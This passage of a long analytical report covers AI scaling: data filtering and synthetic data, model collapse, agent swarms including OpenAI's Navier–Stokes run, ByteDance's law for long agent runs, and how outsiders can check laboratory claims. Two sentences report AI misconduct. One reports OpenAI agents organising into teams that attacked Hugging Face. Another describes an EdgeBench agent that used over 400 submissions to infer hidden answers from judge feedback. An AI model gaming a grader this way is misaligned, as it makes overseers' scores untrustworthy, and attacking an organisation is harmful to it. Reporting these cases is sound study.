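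Sorscher's team saw better-than-power-law scaling in image recognition experiments. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, they could remove about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, but most of the scoring methods they compared worked poorly on a dataset that large. The larger obstacle for language models is that pruning needs a surplus of text, so it can save training compute today but offers little help once text is scarce.

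Ordinary filtering has more modest aims and a better record. Villalobos and colleagues cite one project whose filters removed about 30% of a web dataset and produced text that beat human-curated collections, and another that got its best results by discarding half of an already deduplicated dataset. In the 2024 DataComp-LM project, Li and colleagues started with 240 trillion tokens of raw web text and used a small classifier to pick out the best documents. Their 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Llama 3 8B on a broad set of tests, with 6.6 times less training compute. The gain is large, but the two models differ in more than their filters. The classifier was also trained on examples of questions and helpful answers, so it may favour text that resembles the tests.

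A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with a large compute budget has to repeat it more often. The table applies Muennighoff's law to this trade-off. It assumes a pool of 10 trillion tokens, a strict filter that keeps the best 1 trillion, and a loose one that keeps 4 trillion. It also assumes that each token from the strict filter is worth 1.5 tokens from the loose one.

| Training tokens | Epochs, strict filter | Effective tokens, strict filter | Epochs, loose filter | Effective tokens, loose filter |
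|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1.5 trillion | 0.25 | 1.0 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 10 | 11.7 trillion | 2.5 | 9.7 trillion |
| 20 trillion | 20 | 17.9 trillion | 5 | 18.1 trillion |
| 40 trillion | 40 | 22.8 trillion | 10 | 31.3 trillion |

The strict filter is better up to almost 20 trillion training tokens, and the loose one is better after that. The switch would probably come earlier in practice, because Muennighoff's law ignores overfitting. Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 in models that match images with captions, where the best filter became less strict as compute grew. A filter that does well in a small experiment can therefore be the wrong choice for a large run, and a lab that reports only the small experiment will overstate the gain.

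### Rewriting text that already exists

Synthetic data can loosen the limit on repetition. In rephrasing, a model rewrites a web page in another style, such as an encyclopedia article or questions and answers. The new version adds no facts about the world, but it gives the model being trained another way to learn the same facts, and it is harder to memorise word for word.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, compared repeating text with rewriting it for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. It trained one version on the original text for ten epochs and another on ten different rewrites for one epoch each. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the first scored 23.8% and the second 28.9%. Mechanical variation helps less than rewriting. Chai and Xiong varied how the tokenizer split repeated text, which helped only when they repeated the text heavily.

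In the most systematic public study, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text, but a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. Rephrasing the text with a model much larger than 8 billion parameters did not reliably help. Synthetic textbooks, which a model writes from scratch, did worse than rephrased text, especially at small data budgets.

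A comparison of training speed leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third as many as training on it. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters writes a third of the training text for a model with 1 billion. Generation then adds almost 90% to the training compute, and a fivefold saving shrinks to about 2.6-fold. If the model being trained has 100 billion parameters instead, generation adds less than 1%. A developer can also reuse the text for later models. The saving is therefore more believable for large models, but nobody has published a comparable experiment at that size.

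### Problems with checked answers

A program that checks answers supplies information the model lacks. The model writes many solutions, the program discards the wrong ones, and the developer trains on the rest. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes how this works for software. A model tries to fix a reported bug, and the developer keeps the attempt if it passes the project's own tests and new tests that a model writes for that bug. Such data are now common in the later stages of training and have begun to enter pretraining. Because developers often generate them to close a gap on a benchmark, a model can also learn the benchmark's format and then perform worse than expected in ordinary use.

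The compute needed to produce this text depends on how often the model succeeds. If one attempt in three is right, generating a usable token takes about as much compute as training on it. If one in a hundred is right, it takes about 33 times as much. Developers can sustain this for a while, and the compute needed falls as the model improves, provided that harder problems are available.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind described in 2024, is the clearest case of a model that learned almost entirely from synthetic data. The team generated about 100 million theorems with proofs, using a program that derives every step by fixed rules. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems without having seen any human proofs. When trained on a fifth of the data, it still solved 21. Using five times as much data therefore led to four more solved problems. That is a useful gain, but it isn't evidence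 that performance rises steeply with data, and 30 problems are too few to fit a curve.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distilling a larger model into a smaller one has a built-in limit. In 2025, Qin and colleagues at Microsoft had large models write mathematics questions and answers from concepts found in web documents, then trained smaller models on them. The smaller models' performance followed a scaling law, but the gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens. The team projected that a model with 8 billion parameters would peak at about 1 trillion tokens, and one with 3 billion parameters at 4 trillion.

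Distillation also takes more compute than it appears to, because the larger model may have to be trained first. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found in 2025 that distillation beats ordinary training when the larger model already exists or will teach many smaller ones. If a developer would have to train the larger model just to teach one smaller model, it is generally better to train the smaller model directly.

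A student model can sometimes beat its teacher on particular tests. Microsoft reported that phi-4, a 2024 model with 14 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on science and mathematics questions, even though GPT-4o had generated much of its synthetic text. Data selection and checking probably explain much of that result. The leading laboratory has no stronger model to learn from, so distillation at the frontier works only if the teacher gets extra help, such as long reasoning, a checker or an ensemble. Kim's team compressed an ensemble of eight models into a single model the size of one member and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

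### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that errors accumulate when models learn from text that other models wrote, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. Each model was worse than the one before, and rare content disappeared first.

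When each model trains on text generated by the previous one, sampling alone can eliminate rare facts. If a fact appears in one text in a thousand and each generation produces a thousand texts, there is about a 37% chance that none of them contains it. Once the fact is missing, no later model can learn it. In the experiment, keeping 10% of the original text made the damage much smaller.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers do not throw away their old data. When the researchers added each generation's text to the real text and all earlier generated text, the loss stopped rising. They also proved this for linear regression, a simple statistical model. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if synthetic data replace real data. When data accumulate instead, the i-th batch is about 1/i of the pool and contributes an error proportional to 1/i².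 The sum of all these terms is π²/6, so the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation.

The two results therefore differ in whether the original data stay in the training set. Accumulation makes the dataset larger and training more expensive with every generation, and Kim and colleagues object that Gerstgrasser's comparisons matched neither compute nor data. In their own, more direct experiment, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mix of its predecessor's output and the real text. Its loss fell to about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size.

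A model that avoids collapse may still not improve with more data. In a 2024 theoretical model, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from improving the result. More samples average out random errors but not a bias that all the samples share. Kang's team saw no such effect with rephrased text at the scales they tested, but mixtures containing synthetic textbooks showed some signs of it. A forecaster can safely discount predictions that synthetic data will ruin future models, but it is more likely to make their performance plateau.

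### Sorting the methods with the five tests

Filtering, deduplication and stronger weight decay are efficiency gains. Each has a best setting, so developers cannot keep gaining by increasing it, and the evidence from Kim's team suggests a constant saving. These gains may be larger than most. If the filter accounts for most of the 6.6-fold saving in compute, it saves more than nearly every single improvement to the transformer since 2017.

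Repetition, ensembling and rephrasing convert compute into data. They pass the test of prediction fairly well at small scale, since using Lovelace's law to pick models gave better results than using its rivals. They fail the test of saturation, because repetition stops helping after 5 to 15 epochs in most of these experiments, the benefit of adding models to an ensemble shrinks roughly as 1/K for K models, and Moonshot limited itself to at most two rewrites of each text. Combining these methods might stretch the available text about tenfold. The pretraining law could then hold for two or three more years, which matters a great deal for a forecast but adds no new term to the formula.

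Checked generation is the only method here without an obvious ceiling, because a program can produce new problems indefinitely and reject wrong answers without human help. It passes the range test in geometry, and probably in mathematics and programming. Nobody has published an out-of-range test of it in a large language model, or compared it with equal spending on RL, which needs the same problems and checkers. If the supply of good problems limits both, they are the same dimension. Whether checked generation transfers to subjects without a checker is just as uncertain.

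### What laboratories disclose

Developers of open models disclose the most. Microsoft reported that synthetic text made up 40% of phi-4's training tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%, and that training went through the synthetic text about 14 times. Alibaba said that Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens included text extracted from documents and synthetic text from its specialised mathematics and coding models, but did not say how much of each. Moonshot gave a total of 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2 and described its rewriting method.

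The leading American laboratories disclose less. OpenAI declined to say in its 2023 GPT-4 report how it built its dataset, and Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Opus 4 lists internally generated data as one of several sources but gives no amounts. Neither document plots loss against the quantity of synthetic text. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a better base model from one of these laboratories resulted from more compute, better text or more synthetic data.

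## Are agent swarms and long-running agents a new dimension?

As a single agent reasons for longer, the user waits longer for the answer, and the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, eventually fills up. The two main claims of a new scaling dimension in 2026 are about ways to get past these limits. OpenAI researchers and outside commentators have called swarms of cooperating agents a new scaling law. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, says it has found a law for how agents improve over runs of 12 hours or more. On the evidence so far, both look mostly like inference compute in another form. Swarms mainly save time, and each doubling of a long run's length brings a smaller gain than the one before.

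### What OpenAI changed in training

Agent swarms came to public attention in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The newsletter Understanding AI attributes this cooperation to training, drawing on later interviews with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

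Older multi-agent systems also used a formal hierarchy of agents that their designers fixed in advance. OpenAI's newer agents create their own structure for each task. Brown said this behaviour was very difficult to train, but he credited the success mainly to models becoming more general and powerful, and did not say what else had changed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much compute the cooperative training took, or how well the same model would cooperate without it.

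In *Noam Brown*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Brown described swarms as a way of scaling inference compute in parallel instead of in sequence. He considers this less efficient than having one agent reason for longer, because no agent in a swarm has all the context, but he said that nobody wants to wait three years for a response. He also said that there is little good science on swarms as large as OpenAI's.

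### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI described the largest known swarm in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

1. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. Agents could exchange messages only within their group.
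2. A group of nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours.
3. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
4. During the run, they replaced the model with a version that had received more training.
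5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to write a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If the 10,000 agents produced most of these, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent a message roughly every 48,000 tokens, so they probably spent most of their effort working alone.

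OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an outside guess of about $1 million for OpenAI's own computing costs.

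The proof is probably sound, but it covers the versions of the official problem with an outside force, whereas most people mean the versions without one, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean code does not faithfully translate the written proof. At one step, for example, the written proof states a stronger estimate than the code proves. The computer check therefore does not guarantee that the written proof is right. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

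On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a proof without an outside force. Nobody outside their team had reported confirming it when Hindustan Times covered it in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

Even a flawless proof would be weak evidence of how results depend on the number of agents, because OpenAI ran no comparison with fewer agents. According to Understanding AI, Brown said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. He said 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but such runs are so expensive that OpenAI had not tried. He gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit and the rest to the strength of the new model.

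Nobody can measure such a share from one run, because the model and the number of agents may both have been necessary. A single agent working at the average speed of these agents would need about a century to write 130 billion tokens, although it would avoid much duplicated work. The researchers' guidance, the Euler solution and the change of model partway through also contributed. The Euler run used about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes, so a much smaller swarm could also solve an open problem. But the two problems differ too much for these runs to show how results scale with agent-hours.

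### Tests that vary the number of agents

The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 includes a more useful comparison. Understanding AI reports that the largest gain came from going from one agent to 10, and that adding more agents helped much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time, so on these tasks the extra agents mostly produced the same result sooner.

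The robotics benchmark *RoboTeam* (2026) shows a similar pattern. It compares how well one agent and three kinds of multi-agent system control many robot arms. All four systems eventually completed between 27 and 29 tasks, but within six hours the multi-agent systems had completed 22 or 23 and the single agent 14. On tasks that both completed, the multi-agent systems were typically 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast. With the largest teams, a typical task took the single agent 22 hours and a hierarchical system 5.5 hours. The faster systems used more tokens because more agents had to read the same information.

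Teams of agents can also get better results than a single agent, but the comparison is often unequal. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams on 200 tasks in which agents receive a finished program without its code and have to rebuild it. A lead agent divided the work among four or five workers. The teams scored higher than a single agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. The single agent stopped after about 20 actions, while the teams took between 44 and 140. The study did not match the budgets, so part of the gain may come from doing more work, which a single agent could also have done.

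In the same experiments, adding workers who explored the program and planned the new version kept improving the result as the team grew, but adding workers who wrote or tested code stopped helping beyond four. This was because more writers split the code into more files, which the lead then had to fit together, and more testers found little that was new. A team of 17 with cheap planners came within 1.4 points of a team of five expensive agents, at 70% lower cost. On another benchmark, which supplies an outline of the code, help with writing improved the result more than help with planning. The benefit of adding agents therefore depends on what they do, and the point where results level off on one task is a poor guide to where they will on another.

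The main evidence that swarms do more than save time is a paper that Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley published in September 2026. According to Understanding AI, teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team reached the end. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. A claim of a new dimension needs this kind of comparison, but this one covers only a few examples.

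The futurist Ramez Naam reviewed the available experiments in a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion. He concludes that more agents help with speed but much less with harder problems, and he ranks the possible returns:

- **Power law.** Output grows as the number of agents raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents, and with 0.2 it takes 32 times as many.
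- **Logarithmic.** Each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points.
- **Sub-logarithmic.** Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the gain may stop altogether.

Naam places the clearest evidence on larger teams in the last two groups. He acknowledges that the data are thin and that better ways of dividing work could change his conclusion. That conclusion fits Anthropic's test well, but it is less secure as a general rule because most of the experiments with a known design used models or software not built for large swarms.

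In the main experiments by Samway's team, workers could not message one another. Naam extrapolates curves from about 100 agents to a billion, much further than any of the data can support.

### How much time a larger swarm saves

Economists have long studied the same problem in human research teams, where adding people gets a job done sooner but takes more hours of work in total. They describe it with a parameter, λ, for how well the work divides:

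speed-up = N^λ

N is the number of workers, and λ measures how much adding workers speeds up the work. If λ is 1, twice as many workers finish in half the time, and if it is 0, extra workers make no difference. Economists call the speedup lost when λ falls between these values "stepping on toes". Understanding AI reports that Ord estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, in line with estimates for human teams.

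Because N agents finish only N^λ times as fast, the job takes N^(1−λ) times as much work in total. The table shows both effects.

| Agents | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Total work, λ = 0.5 | Speed-up, λ = 0.7 | Total work, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2× | 3.2× | 5× | 2× |
| 100 | 10× | 10× | 25× | 4× |
| 1,000 | 32× | 32× | 126× | 8× |
| 10,000 | 100× | 100× | 631× | 16× |

If these values applied to the Navier–Stokes run, 10,000 agents would have worked 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would have needed one to six years. A swarm of 1,000 would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of 88 hours, but would have done only a third to a half as much total work. Brown's guess that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well is therefore plausible if a wait of about two weeks is acceptable.

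The calculation has two weak points. Ord's estimate is for a different model, and the formula holds only if a single agent could finish the job at all. The calculation also doesn't measure how much a result improves when a swarm has more time than it needs. That depends on how an agent's performance grows over a long run, which is the subject of ByteDance's claim.

### ByteDance's law for long runs

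In July 2026, ByteDance's research group, Seed, announced a "new scaling law" in *EdgeBench* (2026). The accompanying paper, by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), covers 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts took 57 hours on average for the tasks with recorded times. While working on a task, an agent can test its work locally and submit it to a separate judge, which returns a score or other feedback.

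Five models attempted every task three times, for 12 hours each time. With some longer runs, this came to about 38,000 hours. Zhu's team recorded the best score so far at each moment, averaged it over all tasks, and fitted an S-curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

This is the same S-curve as for reinforcement learning, but with a starting score of zero and hours, t, in place of compute. Smax is the ceiling, tmid is the time at which the score reaches half that ceiling, and β is the steepness. The average R² was 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit.

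For Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, the fitted ceiling is 55 points out of 100, tmid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93. The table compares the formula with the measured scores.

| Hours | Measured score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 44.9 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.2 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| 24 | – | 52.8 |
| 48 | – | 53.8 |

Doubling the run from two hours to four added almost seven points. ByteDance's law predicts that doubling it from 12 hours to 24 would add about two, and the next doubling one. If the law is right, the gains from longer runs level off early, at least for this model on these tasks. After 12 hours, an agent would already have more than 90% of what it will ever get from more time.

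### Why a high R² is weak evidence

R² measures how much of the variation in the data a curve accounts for. When a score rises by tens of points, most of the variation is the rise itself, so almost any smooth curve that rises in roughly the same way gets a high R². Recording the best score so far also helps produce a high R², because that score can never fall.

Other curves fit ByteDance's data almost as well. The chosen S-curve had a typical error of 0.390 points, and three other S-curves had errors between 0.398 and 0.404. Even a straight line against the logarithm of time, which never levels off, had an error of only 0.717 points. If an error of 0.39 corresponds to an R² of 0.998, an error of 0.717 corresponds to roughly 0.993. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the fit alone is not enough to choose between the S-curves.

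Averaging over many tasks also produces a smooth curve, even if progress on each task is sudden. Suppose that an agent scores nothing on a task until it finds the key idea, then immediately gets full marks. The average score at any moment is the share of tasks on which it has found the idea. If the time this takes ranges from minutes to days across tasks, that share follows a smooth S-curve against the logarithm of time. In ByteDance's data, some tasks do show long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the error of the fit shrinks steadily as more tasks are averaged. The law therefore describes the benchmark as a whole and cannot be used to predict how much another 12 hours would help on a particular task.

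Zhu's team prefers its formula because it follows from a theory of learning. The theory assumes that a task consists of many small pieces, and that each piece the agent solves helps it solve others. Progress is then proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share solved so far. The theory also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the search required, so the difficulty an agent can reach grows with the logarithm of time. Together, these assumptions give the fitted S-curve. But the average follows that curve only if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, and the individual curves range from early plateaus to late breakthroughs.

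Predicting later results is a better test of a curve than fitting it to results already known. When the team fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest, the typical error was below one point for every model. This was a limited test, because the run was less than twice as long as the fitted part and Opus 4.8 gained only about three points in that time. The team also had runs of 28 and 72 hours, but it fitted new curves to them instead of predicting them from the first 12 hours.

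The fitted ceilings also call for caution. GLM-5.1 has the highest, at 63 points, although it came fourth after 12 hours with 37.4. According to its formula, it would pass Opus 4.8's ceiling after about 16 days. That could happen, but 12 hours of data probably can't determine the ceiling of a model that is still far below it. Opus 4.8's ceiling is more credible because its curve has already flattened.

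### Do agents learn during a long run?

The paper's strongest evidence is an experiment that has little to do with its formula. Zhu's team ran Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts, counting only the best attempt. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, compared with 36.1 for the best of the separate attempts. The agent was therefore using what it had learned earlier in the run, not just benefiting from more chances. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison on FrontierMath, some newer models also did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

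This makes a long run a better use of inference compute than repeated attempts on such tasks. A long run also requires feedback, and ByteDance's judge scores the agent's work repeatedly, which few employers or clients would do. Frequent scoring can let an agent find the answers without solving the problem, as the team found while building the benchmark. On a fluid-flow task, one agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from the reported errors. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best attempt that modelled the physics scored 0.165. The team changed or removed the tasks on which it found such tricks.

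### "Doubles every three months"

ByteDance's second claim is that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. This is a trend across model releases, so it reflects everything developers changed between models and does not show how much agents gain from increasing any single input.

The evidence is also much narrower than for the first claim. It comes from 18 tasks, chosen because the models had similar scores on their first attempt. "Learning speed" means points gained in two hours. The trend line uses only the two leading models at each release date, from September 2025 to spring 2026. Over the 221 days from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.5, the gain grew about eightfold, or only three doublings. The slope depends on a few models, and one unusually weak model at the start would make it much steeper.

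The trend cannot last long on this scale either. The models began at about 7 points out of 100, so an agent that gained 25 points in two hours could not double that gain twice. Hours are also an imperfect measure of effort, because a model on faster hardware can do more in the same time. But Zhu and colleagues show that a larger share of newer models' submissions beat their previous best score, which suggests that some of the progress is real learning and not just faster work. The claim is best read as a sign that agents improved quickly over eight months.

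### Inference compute under another name?

The two claims are closely related, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a swarm with λ = 0.5 works on ByteDance's tasks for two hours, and working faster has the same effect as working for longer. Ten agents would then do as well as one agent would in 6.3 hours, so we can calculate their score with the formula for Opus 4.8.

| Agents | Equivalent hours for one agent | Predicted score | Gain from ten times as many agents |
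|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 38.6 | – |
| 10 | 6.3 | 48.0 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 52.4 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 54.1 | 1.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten agents. If the swarms work for 12 hours instead of two, the lead of 100 agents over ten shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.0. Anthropic's test had both features, so its result can be explained without assuming that swarms have a special power. The calculation also reconciles Ord with Naam. Speed can keep growing as a power of the number of agents while the score levels off, because the extra speed moves the swarm further along a curve that is already flat.

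Swarms therefore have a strong case on only one of the five tests, how far developers can increase the input. Going from one agent to ten thousand spans four orders of magnitude, but the comparisons described here stop at about 100. None of them fitted a law to small swarms and used it to predict how a larger one would perform. At equal spending, one agent with enough time usually beats a swarm, as Brown himself expects. Long runs do better than repeated attempts at equal spending, but on ByteDance's tasks their gains level off within a day or two.

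Swarms could still be more than this in two ways. First, a swarm has many context windows, so it can work on a problem too large to fit in a single agent's context window. ByteDance's data suggest this limit matters. Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, even though it could keep notes in files in both cases. Overflowing context might also explain why single agents in the Microsoft and Berkeley tests fell short despite having plenty of time.

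The other is that training could raise λ. In the formula, λ is an exponent, so raising it would help larger swarms more. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 would make ten agents 1.6 times as fast as before and 10,000 agents 6.3 times as fast. OpenAI's training for cooperation may already have raised λ somewhat, but showing this would require estimates of λ on the same tasks for models with and without that training.

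## What can outsiders check about a laboratory's scaling claim?

OpenAI could publish a few comparisons to show whether its cooperative training made swarms more efficient, but nobody outside the company can run them. Most claims of a new scaling dimension have this problem. Outsiders can usually establish that a laboratory's models improved, and they can sometimes estimate how much compute the laboratory had. But to check a claim about a scaling dimension, they need to know which input produced the improvement, and they can rarely tell.

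### What a laboratory's chart leaves out

The usual evidence is a chart of a score rising with compute. Without numbers on the compute axis, a reader cannot work out the slope. A rise from 40% to 60% is a gain of 20 points per tenfold increase if the axis covers a factor of 10, but 5 points if it covers a factor of 10,000. The axis may also leave out some of the training compute. Suppose pretraining took 100 units of compute and the developer raises RL from 1 unit to 100. An axis showing only RL compute would cover a hundredfold increase, although total training compute has roughly doubled.

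Readers also need to know how many runs produced the chart. A straight line has two adjustable constants, so it will pass close to almost any three points that rise in order. Ten points from a single run are not independent experiments, because they share the same base model, data and random starting values.

Laboratories rarely publish failed runs. Suppose a laboratory tries ten changes that have no effect, and chance typically moves each score by two points. The best of the ten will look about three points better than the original, and if the laboratory publishes only that one, it has mistaken a chance result for an improvement. Leaving out large failed runs does more harm, because those runs would show the curve flattening.

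Sometimes the points on a chart come from different base models. If the run with the most RL also started from the newest base model, pretraining produced part of the rise. A developer with twenty benchmarks can also choose to show one that resembles the practice problems, or one on which its model has just reached the steep part of the S-curve. A change of harness between two points can also raise the score, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

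The most serious omission is a comparison of the old and new methods at equal compute. Suppose a new method raises a score from 50% to 58% but uses four times as much compute. If the old method would have reached 57% with that much compute, the new method adds only one point, but a chart without the old method's curve shows a gain of eight. Outsiders cannot make this comparison themselves, and the laboratory may never have run the old method with the extra compute.

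### Estimating compute from hardware

Outsiders can estimate the compute for a training run by multiplying the number of chips, their average speed and the length of the run. This works well when the inputs are known. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips averaged 30% to 50% of that speed, the run used between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the highest estimate is less than twice the lowest.

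Such leaks are rare, so analysts often start from a company's whole stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It converts these figures into the equivalent of about 100,000 and 1.7 million H100s, a later Nvidia chip. The conversion depends on which chips OpenAI was using, since newer ones do more work per watt. At the 2023 ratio, 1.9 gigawatts would equal only 950,000 H100s. The 1.7 million figure is more credible because reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 leads to a broadly similar total. It excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add 25%.

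Estimates for other laboratories are weaker. One of Epoch AI's main sources for Anthropic is an internal memo from OpenAI, a competitor. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to guess what share of Google's chips the laboratory uses.

Estimating the compute used in one training run from a company's stock of chips adds much more uncertainty. If OpenAI had used 10% of its 1.7 million H100 equivalents for 90 days, at 40% of their top speed, the run would have taken about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If it had used 40% of the chips at the same speed, the run would have taken about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Estimates for xAI differ even more, although its main data centres are unusually well documented. According to Transformer, some people think xAI completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates are closer to 10^26.

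A tenfold error in estimating training compute can create an apparent breakthrough. If a model took 10^27 FLOP and an analyst enters 10^26, its training recipe seems ten times as efficient as it was. Hardware estimates also rarely separate pretraining from RL or from failed experiments, so even an accurate total is of limited use for checking a claim about RL.

### Looking for a break in the trend

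Another method requires no inside information about any particular laboratory. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the best scores so that 98% of post-trained models fall on or below them, which means about 2% of later models should score above them. If 10% do, something other than pretraining compute has changed. Zhang's team notes that a new kind of recipe or architecture would show up this way.

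The method can detect a change but cannot identify its cause. On the hardest problems in MATH, the team estimates that the limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in its data. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Model size cannot explain these increases because it was the same in each comparison. RL, better training text, distillation and leaked test questions could each explain them, alone or in combination.

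Pretraining compute is also a fairly weak predictor of the line. When Zhang and colleagues applied lines from one period to models from the next, the share of models below the line missed its target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Most of the models are open, and the team's test on closed models had to leave out those whose compute is unknown, including many that prompt claims of new dimensions.

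Analysts can measure progress against time instead of compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several straight and accelerating trends to four measures of ability and compares how well each trend predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. This is good evidence of an important change, but reasoning models combined RL with much longer answers, so the change in trend cannot show how much each contributed.

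### Prices, repeats and private tests

A model's speed gives a clue to its size, because the hardware has to read the model's active parameters from memory to write each token. Suppose a server can read 25 terabytes a second and a model writes 100 tokens a second. The server can read at most 250 gigabytes per token, or 250 billion parameters at one byte each. If the developer stores each parameter in half a byte, the limit doubles to 500 billion. If a small helper model also drafts tokens and the large one accepts three at a time, the limit triples to 1.5 trillion. The model could be far below the limit, because speed also depends on other things. In a mixture-of-experts model, the limit does not count the inactive parameters.

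Prices are no more precise, because they include a profit margin that outsiders don't know. For the Navier–Stokes run, the cost at public prices was more than six times an outside guess of what OpenAI had paid. Even if outsiders knew a model's exact size, they couldn't calculate its training compute without knowing how many tokens it was trained on. Meta trained its small Llama 3 model on almost 100 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla's ratio recommends, so two models of the same size can differ almost a hundredfold in training compute.

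Repeating a method on open models gives much better evidence about the method. Researchers can choose the base model, vary one input at a time and report the failures, but they have much less compute than large laboratories. Khatri's team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study RL, an amount OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied in less than an hour. A gain that disappears in a small repeat may still exist at large scale, and a successful repeat doesn't prove that the laboratory's gain came from the same source. Results can also depend on the open model chosen, as they did in Cheng's experiments.

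Private benchmarks are meant to test a model on questions it hasn't seen before. They work only while the questions stay private, and a laboratory may receive the questions whenever someone tests its model over the internet. Private sets also tend to be small, so their scores are imprecise. On 50 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of about 19 points.

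Statistics can sometimes reveal leaked questions in a public test. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME exam did better on it than their scores on an older set of problems would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did somewhat better, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 15% of the time, so modest leakage remains possible. Even a test with no leaked questions would show only that a model had improved, not which input improved it.

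### How much ordinary progress to subtract

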